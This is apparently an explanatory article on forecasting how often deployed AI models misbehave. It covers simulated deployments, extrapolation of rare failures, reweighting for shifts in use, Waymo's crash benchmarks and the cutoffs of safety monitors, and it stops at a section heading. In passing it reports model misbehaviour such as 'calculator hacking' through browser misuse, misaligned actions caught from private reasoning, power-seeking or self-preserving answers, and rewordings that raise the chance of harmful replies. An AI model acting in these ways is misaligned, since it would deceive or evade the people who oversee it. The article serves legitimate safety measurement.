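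forecast / actual = (GPT-5.4 on old prefixes / GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes) × (GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes / GPT-5.4 in real use)

The model and environment are the same on both sides of the first ratio, so it isolates the effect of the change in conversations. This is a composition effect, expressed as a ratio and calculated using the new model's rates. The conversations match in the second ratio, so any difference comes from the environment. One ratio can be above 1 and the other below 1, in which case the two effects partly cancel.

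For the largest errors, the environment mattered more. With a perfect imitation of the real service, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The total error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also consists of misusing a browser, so differences between the test browser and the real one could easily have added to the error.

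Agents make this harder, because a single task may involve hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites as they were at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers have a second model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge mistook its version for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood then, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. This shows that one judge found the simulation realistic, but it is weaker evidence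 that forecasts for agents will be accurate. Misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 in the simulation did roughly match those in its real Codex use.

### How much did the conversations matter?

Changes in use also matter. The researchers tracked misbehaviour rates week by week while the same model was in service. For the median category, rates varied more within one deployment than from one deployment to the next, but in the categories that varied most, above the 75th percentile, the change of model mattered more.

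The authors warn that this comparison is confounded, because OpenAI adjusted system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and other settings during each deployment. Some of the weekly variation therefore comes from OpenAI's changes rather than from users. Chance may also explain some of it. If the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were spread evenly over seven weeks, a category with 5 cases per 100,000 replies would have averaged one or two cases a week.

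The two findings are compatible because the split into two ratios covers only one change, from conversations in December and January to conversations in March, and compares whole samples, in which weekly swings average out. The weekly figures show how far off a forecast could be if the company based it on an unusual week or compared it with one. Because of these figures, the researchers suggested using only the most recent traffic. Their own sample of GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before they began measuring GPT-5.4. Using only recent traffic isn't clearly the better choice, though, because a longer sample protects better against seasonal patterns, such as the school holidays that affected Anthropic's usage data.

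All four models were also fairly similar. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a large jump in capability, because people would bring the new model tasks that don't occur in the old conversations. Giving a model a new tool or connecting it to other software could have the same effect. This seriously limits the method's use for safety cutoffs, since a model much more capable than its predecessor is the kind most likely to reach one.

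A test on much older conversations gives some idea of how quickly the method degrades. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that volunteers agreed to share in 2023 and 2024.

| | Recent ChatGPT conversations | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average error against real rates | 1.75× | 2.44× |
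| Age of the conversations | Weeks to months | About two to three years |
| Who can use them | OpenAI | Anyone |

Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 63.9 per cent of the time, only somewhat better than chance. They are still useful to outside auditors, who can't sample OpenAI's logs. Outsiders also can't read the models' private reasoning, which the graders use to detect misaligned actions. When the graders didn't have that reasoning, the average error for categories of misaligned actions rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

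The small gap between 1.75 and 2.44 suggests that the mix of conversations may matter little within ordinary chat, even after two years of rapid change. It doesn't show whether the same is true of agents, whose growth has changed use the most, because neither set contains them. WildChat also came from ChatGPT users, so it may be a worse guide to another company's models.

### Failures too rare to sample

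Testers can count only the misbehaviour that appears in a simulation. OpenAI puts the lowest rate its experiments could detect at about one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it contains none.

An audit needs more than one case to find an unknown kind of misbehaviour. For their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that the software would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times. They then calculated how common each type would have to be to keep the chance of missing one or more at 5 per cent, allowing for up to ten new types. For 700,000 conversations, that rate is 2.86 per 100,000, or 20 expected cases of each type. The audit found no new type. If the assumption about the software holds, GPT-5.4 probably had no unknown type of misalignment more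 common than that in the sampled traffic, but it could have had many rarer ones.

Rare failures matter because of the scale of use. If a failure occurs on average once in ten million replies, a simulation of a million replies has about a 10 per cent chance of including it at least once. A service that answers a billion messages a day would produce it about a hundred times daily.

The average failure rate also doesn't show which queries are dangerous. Suppose one query in 100,000 makes the model fail half the time and all other queries are harmless. The average rate is then 5 failures per million queries, and a test with 1,000 queries has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. If the share of dangerous queries rose from 1 to 3 in 100,000, the expected number of failures in a deployment of a million queries would rise from 5 to 15, but the test results would almost certainly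 look the same.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a small test by measuring near misses. A model's replies vary, so a query that it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. They define a query's elicitation probability p as the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a deployment consists of n queries and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

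P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Nobody can measure p for queries that users have yet to send. But the largest values in a small test suggest how large the values in a bigger set will be. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and write Q(n) for the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggest that the scores of the riskiest queries lie near a straight line when plotted against ln n. In terms of probabilities, the line is

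−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

where a, which is negative, and b come from fitting the ten riskiest queries in the test. Because a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows, and Q(n) rises towards 1.

In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 0.01 per cent and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1 per cent. The natural logarithm of the probability moves a quarter of the way to zero, from −9.2 to −6.9, which corresponds to an *a* of about −8. The forecast below assumes that it keeps moving a quarter of the remaining way to zero with every tenfold increase in queries.

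| One query in | Chance that a single reply fails | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and tried to predict how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72 per cent of the time. Their method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

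Some forecasts missed by far more than ten-fold, and the average error was about 50-fold. For most of these tests, the researchers used the probability of one exact sentence as a stand-in for harmful help because it takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword, and the average error was about 1.5-fold. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt. The line predicted fairly accurately how likely a model would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of up to 90,000 prompts.

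The method assumes that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not their kind, and they say that attackers may adapt to the model and users may take it into new settings. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking this directly would be prohibitively expensive.

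### Measuring the risk of each query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of any harmful reply, as judged by another model, instead of using the chance of one fixed sentence as a rough stand-in. To avoid sampling thousands of harmless replies, they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

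Their measurements show that checking only one reply to each request can miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

The estimated risk also depended heavily on wording. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get round any safeguard. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. In a deployment mix that recorded only topics, both wordings would count as the same use. If users' phrasing shifts, perhaps because a successful wording spreads online, the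 risk can change by orders of magnitude even though each topic's share of use stays the same.

To get from single queries to a deployment, Angell and colleagues use

P(at least one of n queries has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is τ or less. If one query in 10,000 exceeds τ, the chance of meeting at least one is about 10 per cent in 1,000 queries and 63 per cent in 10,000. The formula requires the queries to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which an attacker who sends variations of whatever worked last time will violate.

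The researchers estimated F from 30 per cent of the reworded requests and predicted the other 70 per cent well. They appear to have split the requests by individual wording. If so, both parts contained versions of the same requests, which made the test easier than predicting new ones. An F taken directly from the test set also can't be used to estimate risk beyond the riskiest query in that set. If none of 2,300 test queries exceeds τ, the formula gives a risk of zero for a deployment of any size. To estimate the risk from queries riskier than those tested, a company would need an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. So far they have tested their estimates only on small open models that answer once without reasoning first. Their method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of a closed model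 usually lack.

### What forecast error means for a cutoff

The company in the earlier example had a cutoff of 15 misbehaviours per 100,000 uses. Suppose it simulates its next release and gets a forecast of 10 per 100,000. Even with a perfect imitation of the live service, OpenAI's worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. With an error that large in either direction, the real rate could be anywhere from 4 to 25, so the company can't tell from the forecast whether the model will cross the cutoff.

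If the forecast could be wrong by a factor of 2.5, it would have to be below 6 for the company to be confident that the model was under the cutoff. A forecast above 37.5 would mean the model was over the cutoff even if the simulation's estimate was 2.5 times too high. A forecast between 6 and 37.5 would not show which side of the cutoff the model was on.

That margin would not have been enough for GPT-5.4. In the published figures, 4 of the 20 forecasts were off by more than 2.5-fold, and all four were too low. A margin of about 3.5-fold would cover every category except calculator hacking, and would lower the acceptable forecast to roughly 4. Calculator hacking would have passed under either margin, because its forecast was 1.7, but its real rate was 35.2. These numbers come from one release and partly from software that OpenAI has since repaired, but they suggest that the margin should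 be wider for underestimates.

A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. If 20 replies in a simulation of 200,000 show misbehaviour, the forecast is 10 per 100,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 15. With 800,000 replies at the same rate, the interval narrows to between 8 and 12. Neither interval accounts for an unrealistic test environment or a change in what people ask.

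For forecasts in the uncertain range, the company could release the model to a small group first and grade 100,000 real replies. If the true rate were 25 per 100,000, the chance of seeing 15 cases or fewer would be only about 2 per cent. Grading real replies removes the error from the test environment, but early users may not resemble later ones.

A small release can't do the same for a failure that might happen once in the model's lifetime. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure in a deployment, their average error was about 20-fold. With that error, a forecast of 1 per cent could mean a true chance anywhere from 0.05 to 20 per cent. A company that would accept at most a 5 per cent chance of such a failure would need a forecast of 0.25 per cent or less. It would still depend on future users making the same kinds of requests as those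 it tested.

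## How can an estimate be corrected for a new mix of uses?

OpenAI's simulated deployments had a new model answer old conversations, so the forecasts inherited the old mix of uses. A company that knows how its mix has changed, or can guess how it will, can often correct such an estimate without running new tests. The simplest method is post-stratification, which keeps the measured rate of each stratum and combines the rates using the new shares:

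R̂(new) = Σₖ wₖ(new) × rₖ(old)

For the three-stratum service, this correction gives 24.3 misbehaviours per 100,000 uses for the later mix, as already calculated, which exceeds the cutoff of 15. The company could have calculated this at launch, a year before the change in use was complete, from its first test results and a forecast of each stratum's share of uses.

Importance weighting gets the same answer from individual test cases. Each case counts in proportion to how much more common its kind has become.

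| | Share of tests | New share of use | Weight of each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |
| Agentic coding | 9% | 28% | 3.11 |
| Biology research | 1% | 2% | 2.00 |

Suppose the company ran a million tests at launch and found 45 misbehaviours in chat, 54 in coding and 20 in biology research. Multiplying by these weights changes the counts to 35, 168 and 40, for a total of 243 per million tests, or 24.3 per 100,000.

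Importance weighting is the more flexible method because the weights don't have to follow strata. An analyst can train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones, then turn its predictions into a weight for each request that accounts for length, language and wording together. Estimating weights from so many features is difficult. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions the simpler option of calculating weights only for slices of the data that matter to the model's errors.

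### What the weights cost

Reweighting makes an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted cases now decide much of the result. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size. If vᵢ is the weight of case i, then

effective sample size = (Σᵢ vᵢ)² / Σᵢ vᵢ²

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of cases. Suppose a company draws 10,000 tests at 90, 9 and 1 per cent and reweights them to 70, 28 and 2 per cent. The weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 14,556, so the effective sample size is about 6,870, almost a third smaller than the original sample.

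The true loss is larger here because the formula treats every case as equally noisy, but coding has both the highest weight and 12 times as many misbehaviours as chat. Based on the rates themselves, the reweighted tests are only as informative as about 3,860 tests drawn from the new mix. Even 10,000 tests would be far too few, since at these rates they would contain about one misbehaviour.

If the company can choose its tests in advance, it does better to run more of them on rare, risky uses than those uses' share would suggest. The standard error of the post-stratified estimate is

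SE = √( Σₖ wₖ² × rₖ(1 − rₖ) / nₖ )

where nₖ is the number of tests in stratum k. The error from biology research depends on how many biology tests there are, and a representative sample contains very few. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for the best allocation, which is to make nₖ proportional to wₖ√(rₖ(1 − rₖ)).

| How the company divides a million tests | Chat / coding / biology | Standard error per 100,000 uses |
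|---|---|---|
| As at launch | 90% / 9% / 1% | 2.5 |
| As in the new mix | 70% / 28% / 2% | 1.6 |
| Equal thirds | 33% / 33% / 33% | 1.5 |
| Neyman's rule | 39% / 54% / 7% | 1.3 |

Neyman's rule gives about half the standard error of the launch sample, which would need almost four times as many tests to match it. The rule requires a guess at rates the company has not measured, but the guess can be rough. Splitting the tests into equal thirds requires no guess and still gives a slightly smaller standard error than a sample that matches the new mix perfectly. With either method, the company must then weight the results to match the new mix. Without this weighting, the misbehaviour rate under Neyman's rule would be about 48 per 100,000, twice the real rate, because the tests contain so many risky requests.

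### Are the test questions the whole population?

These standard errors assume that each test is a fresh draw from its stratum. Benchmarks often break this assumption, because testers run a limited set of questions several times each. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), which distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

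Suppose a biology test has 100 questions, and a model always fails 10 of them and always passes the rest. Running each question 100 times produces 10,000 answers and gives a benchmark accuracy of exactly 90 per cent. But the test has only a sample of 100 questions, so the estimate of generalised accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points, however often the testers repeat them.

Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can lead to different conclusions about which model is better. In NIST's *New Report*, which covers 22 models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual formula for a standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

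Keller and colleagues also tried generalised linear mixed models, a regression method common in other sciences. In its simplest form, such a model works like the one behind Epoch's index, but it gives a difficulty to each question instead of each benchmark and assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve. The method gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy, but it relies on assumptions that may be wrong. Evaluators can check some of these, and can also use the method to see where the variation in results comes from. The AI models scored about 83 per cent on two tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Results varied more from question to question on the penguin task. On the fallacy task, a model was more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. More questions would therefore do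 most to improve the penguin estimate, while more attempts at each question would help more with the fallacy estimate.

None of this corrects for a new mix of uses, because "similar questions" means questions like those in the benchmark, which may not resemble what customers ask. The statistical model gives a better estimate for each stratum, with a realistic margin of error, but the company still has to supply each stratum's share of use.

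### Does each kind of request carry the same risk as before?

Both post-stratification and importance weighting assume that the rate of misbehavior within each stratum has stayed the same. For a fixed model, this is nearly true if each stratum is one exact input, including the system prompt and settings, because the model is then equally likely to misbehave each time. The assumption is much less safe if a stratum is a broad label such as "coding".

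The company that merged chat and coding into "general use" would have measured a rate of 10 per 100,000 for that category at launch. After the shift, general use makes up 98 per cent of the mix and biology research 2 per cent, so post-stratification gives 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 200 = 13.8. This corrected estimate is below the cutoff of 15, but the service's real rate is 24.3.

In statistics, covariate shift is the assumption that the distribution of the inputs X changes but the probability of an outcome Y given the input, P(Y | X), does not. Label shift is the assumption that the share of each outcome changes while the distribution of inputs for a given outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same.

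Whether to assume covariate shift or label shift depends largely on what causes what. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives weather forecasting as a case where label shift makes no sense, because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain. Label shift makes more sense for diagnosis, because a disease produces its symptoms. For AI systems, a request leads to the model's reply, so covariate shift is the natural assumption for misbehaviour rates. But a user's hidden intention leads to the request, so label shift is more plausible if the share of attackers grows. The same innocent-looking question is then more likely to come from an attacker than before, and weighting by type of question would miss this.

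Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Doctors train it when 0.1 per cent of patients have the disease, and it flags about 0.1 per cent. In January it suddenly flags 5 per cent. Under label shift, the classifier's error rates on sick and healthy patients have not changed, so the true share of sick patients, π, follows from the share flagged, f:

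f = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π), so π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of sick patients the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients it flags. If these are 60 per cent and 0.04 per cent, which is consistent with the flags in the original data, then the true rate of sickness in January is about 8.3 per cent. With more than two classes, the same equation becomes a system of equations based on the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes each class for each of the others.

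The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as its error rates are known and it can at least partly tell the classes apart. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, and that the estimate's error is larger when the classifier is weak. They note that epidemiologists used a forerunner of their estimator in 1966.

In 2002 Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published a method that uses a classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. It takes the old class shares as its first estimate of the new ones, rescales each predicted probability by the ratio of the estimated new share to the old, averages the results to get a better estimate, and repeats this until the estimate settles. This is a form of expectation–maximisation, or EM. It uses more of the information in each prediction, but the probabilities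 must be accurate to begin with.

### Corrections for language models that grade

Label shift is a common problem when language models grade other models' replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that researchers build calibration sets to study the grading model's errors but test sets to be realistic, so the share of bad answers usually differs between the two.

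The error can be large. Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of lies and 5 per cent of honest replies, and researchers calibrate it on a set where half the replies are lies. In that set, 94.7 per cent of flagged replies and 9.5 per cent of unflagged replies are lies. In real use, only 1 per cent of replies are lies, and the judge flags 5.85 per cent of all replies. If the researchers apply the calibration percentages to the flagged and unflagged replies in real use, they estimate a lying rate of 14.5 per cent. The formula from the pneumonia example gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), which is the correct 1 per cent.

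That works because the example has label shift built in. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested how corrections perform when nobody has arranged the shift. It tried to convert a judge's scores in one domain into accurate probabilities in another, and measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared error of those probabilities. In an artificial case designed to suit importance weighting, that method cut the error from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as weights calculated from the true distributions did. Under artificial label shift, EM cut the error from 0.233 to 0.214, but using the true class shares would have cut it to 0.173. None of the corrections helped when the relation between score and outcome had changed.

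Real transfers from one kind of text to another fitted neither assumption. Importance weighting left the error unchanged at 0.362, while EM increased it by 0.023 on average and did harm in about half the cases. The old and new texts were so different that a classifier could tell them apart perfectly. After the researchers capped extreme weights, nearly all the weights were the same, which gave an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. The correction had done nothing, but an analyst might be reassured by the high effective sample size.

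It is therefore risky to choose a correction on theoretical grounds without checking it against data. The company in the example could grade 50,000 of its recent coding conversations. It should find about 30 misbehaviours if the coding rate is still 60 per 100,000, and about 60 if the rate has doubled. Coding contributes 16.8 of the forecast 24.3, so this check covers most of the estimate. The company should also confirm that the change in shares is real. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that most correction methods assume only one source of change, although a shift in the population and a fault in the data can occur together. If the coding share rose only because a new classifier labels more conversations as coding, the weights will correct for a change in use that never happened.

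### Uses that no test covered

Weighting can't correct for a use that did not exist when the company ran its tests, because the weight would be the use's new share divided by zero. Lipton and colleagues formally exclude this case by requiring that every class in the new data also appear in the old data.

Without any data on the new use, the company can only put bounds on the aggregate. Let u be the new use's share, R_known the rate over all other uses, and r_max the highest rate the new use could have. Then

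(1 − u) × R_known ≤ R ≤ (1 − u) × R_known + u × r_max

Suppose that soon after launch, with the rate at 11.9 per 100,000, the company lets the model operate laboratory equipment, and this takes up 1 per cent of use. The other uses contribute 0.99 × 11.9, or about 11.8. R is therefore 11.8 if the model never misbehaves with the equipment and 1,011.8 if it always does, so the company can't tell whether R is above or below a cutoff of 15. If the company left the new use out, it would report 11.9, implicitly assuming that operating the equipment is as safe as the average conversation.

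The range narrows if we assume that the new use is no riskier than biology research, at 200 per 100,000. R is then at most 13.8. But nothing in the data supports that assumption, and a model that controls equipment may well be more dangerous than one that answers questions.

It is more useful to calculate how risky the new use would have to be to push the score over the cutoff. The company has 15 − 11.78 = 3.22 to spare, so the new use's rate would have to exceed 3.22 / 0.01 = 322 per 100,000. If the model doesn't misbehave in about 930 tests, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 322 per 100,000. The company should plan for more tests, because a model with an acceptable rate of 200 per 100,000 would get through 930 without misbehaving only about 16 per cent of the time.

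### How Waymo adjusts its comparison with human drivers

Waymo has publicly used post-stratification since 2024 to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. Its cars spend more time than most drivers in busy districts, where people crash more often, so the company adjusts the human rate to account for this. Adjusting the human rate rather than Waymo's own is sensible because there are enough human crashes to estimate a rate for each small area. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in only about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed.

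Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell they divided the human crashes that police recorded in 2022 by the miles people drove there. They then averaged the cells' rates, weighting each by Waymo's miles in that cell:

adjusted benchmark = Σₛ mₛ × λₛ / Σₛ mₛ

where mₛ is Waymo's mileage in cell s and λₛ the human crash rate. In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, or by 38 per cent. The increase was 14 per cent in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, and 21 per cent in Los Angeles. The team left out cells without human mileage data, but these held only 0.01 per cent of Waymo's miles. Even if people crashed there a hundred times as often as elsewhere, the benchmark would rise by only about 1 per cent.

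Crash rates also vary with the time of day. In San Francisco, Waymo drove 40.5 per cent of its miles between 6.30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1 per cent for human drivers, and most kinds of crash are more common during those hours. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the human crash rate by 5 to 16 per cent, depending on how serious the crash was. The exception was fatal crashes, for which the adjustment lowered the rate by 2 per cent, with a wide margin of error. Waymo does not use this adjustment in its published results because its main source of human mileage gives only annual averages.

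The correction changed as Waymo's service grew. Its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the adjustment lowered the human crash rate. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that after the commercial launch, the adjusted rate was more than 30 per cent above the county's average. A cutoff fixed at the county average would have been too lenient in the early tests and too strict later, even if the cars drove equally well throughout.

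For all cities together, the adjustment made the benchmark 18 per cent higher for airbag crashes and 29 per cent higher for crashes with injuries, on data up to July 2024, according to the release notes from Waymo (2025). The latest results, from Waymo's safety page, run to June 2026. They give these rates for crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

| | Million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Adjusted human benchmark | Waymo lower by |
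|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta area | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Airbag crashes were also 82 per cent less common than the benchmark, and crashes with serious or fatal injuries 95 per cent less common.

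Everyone who developed the method worked for Waymo, and the adjustment makes Waymo look better, so its effect on the result is worth checking. If the 2024 percentages still hold, removing the adjustment would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82 per cent to about 77 per cent for injuries and 79 per cent for airbag deployments. The adjustment therefore changes Waymo's advantage little, whereas Goodall's adjustment for road type removed most of Autopilot's. Outsiders can also redo the calculation, because Waymo publishes its mileage for each cell. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues want other developers to publish their mileage too, since US regulators require companies to report crashes but not the miles driven, and calculating a crash rate requires both.

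Reweighting by place can't remove some differences. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) objects that the human benchmark includes old cars without modern safety features. A study that the insurer Swiss Re ran with Waymo suggests these older cars make little difference to the comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

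The totals are also cumulative, so they respond slowly to change. In June 2026, Waymo reported on more than 220 million miles and stressed that its safety record had held steady despite new airport routes and a larger service area around San Francisco. It has added about 51 million miles since then. If its cars had crashed twice as often in those miles as before, the overall advantage would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 per cent. Waymo says that splitting its data by period or software version would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. This is true of serious crashes but less so of the roughly 180 injury crashes so far.

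Waymo adds new cities to its comparison with human drivers in stages. It added a human benchmark for Austin in March 2025. That June it published its mileage for Atlanta but left the city out of the comparison and the combined total because the cars had driven too little there. It added Atlanta in June 2026, with 5.4 million miles. Even the latest total for Atlanta, 8.6 million miles, is too small to assess the most serious crashes. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in these crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 of them over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

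Waymo has not yet applied the freeway benchmarks from Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, saying that it has driven too few freeway miles to judge. Until it does, any freeway miles in its total of 271.3 million would make its result look too good, as they did Autopilot's. Waymo does not state whether the total includes any, but the effect is probably small. If 5 per cent of the miles were on freeways and had no injury crashes, Waymo's rate on other roads would be 0.71 instead of 0.67, and its advantage there would be 81 per cent.

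## What happens to the cutoff of a running monitor, and when should it be reset?

A change in the mix of uses affects monitors as well as estimates, because it can change how many alerts a monitor raises and what share of them are genuine.

Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of bad requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of good ones. The table shows the results for a million requests at two levels of prevalence.

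| Prevalence | Bad requests | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |

At the lower prevalence, good requests outnumber bad ones so heavily that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than the monitor's 95 correct alerts. When prevalence rises tenfold, the number of false alarms hardly changes and about half of all alerts are correct. The monitor now misses 50 bad requests instead of 5, though reviewers might think it had improved because a larger share of its alerts are correct.

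Hospitals have the same difficulty with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model caught 62 per cent of the sepsis cases and raised no alert in 87.6 per cent of the other stays, yet only 14.5 per cent of its alerts were correct. If sepsis were twice as common and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 26 per cent would be correct.

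False alarms can also rise even when prevalence stays the same. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless requests from biology researchers and 0.05 per cent of those from everyone else. If researchers grow from 1 to 5 per cent of users, and all users send the same number of requests, false alarms more than double, from 695 to 1,475 per million harmless requests.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

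The correction for a new prevalence uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Let π be the prevalence of bad requests and s the monitor's score. By Bayes' rule,

P(bad | s) / P(good | s) = [P(s | bad) / P(s | good)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds that a request with score s is bad. The last factor is the prior odds, before anyone looks at the score. The ratio between them measures how much more often bad requests receive that score than good ones do. If only the prevalence changes, this ratio stays the same, and dividing the new equation by the old one gives

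new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

When the prevalence of bad requests rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the prior odds rise by a factor of about 10. A request that used to have a 10 per cent chance of being bad (odds of 0.11) now has a 53 per cent chance (odds of 1.11).

To choose a cutoff, a company can compare how bad it is to miss a bad request with how bad it is to review a good one. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the company should flag a request with probability p of being bad when 99p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1 per cent. This rule doesn't depend on prevalence, so the cutoff can stay at 1 per cent as long as that ratio holds and the company keeps its probabilities up to date. A cutoff on the raw score has to move when prevalence changes, as this invented scale shows.

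| Raw score | Chance of being bad at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 70 | 1% | 9% |
| 80 | 10% | 53% |

The raw cutoff should fall from 70 to about 60. If the company left it at 70, it would ignore requests with up to a 9 per cent chance of being bad, when it had meant to accept a chance of at most 1 per cent. Lowering the raw cutoff gives reviewers more work. If there aren't enough reviewers, the company may have to raise the 1 per cent cutoff, but it would then be openly deciding to miss more bad requests.

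The company also needs to know the new prevalence. It could estimate this from the share of requests the monitor flags, as in the earlier pneumonia example, but the estimate will be wrong if the false-alarm rate has changed too. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is bad throughout and the monitor catches 95 per cent of them. When the biology researchers arrive, the flagged share rises from 0.079 to 0.157 per cent. Using the old false-alarm rate, the company would estimate a prevalence of about 9 in 10,000, nine times the true figure. It would then lower its raw cutoff and produce still more false alarms.

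Reviewing 100 alerts would be enough to avoid this mistake. About 6 would be genuine if the researchers caused the rise, and about 56 if prevalence had really risen ninefold.

### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

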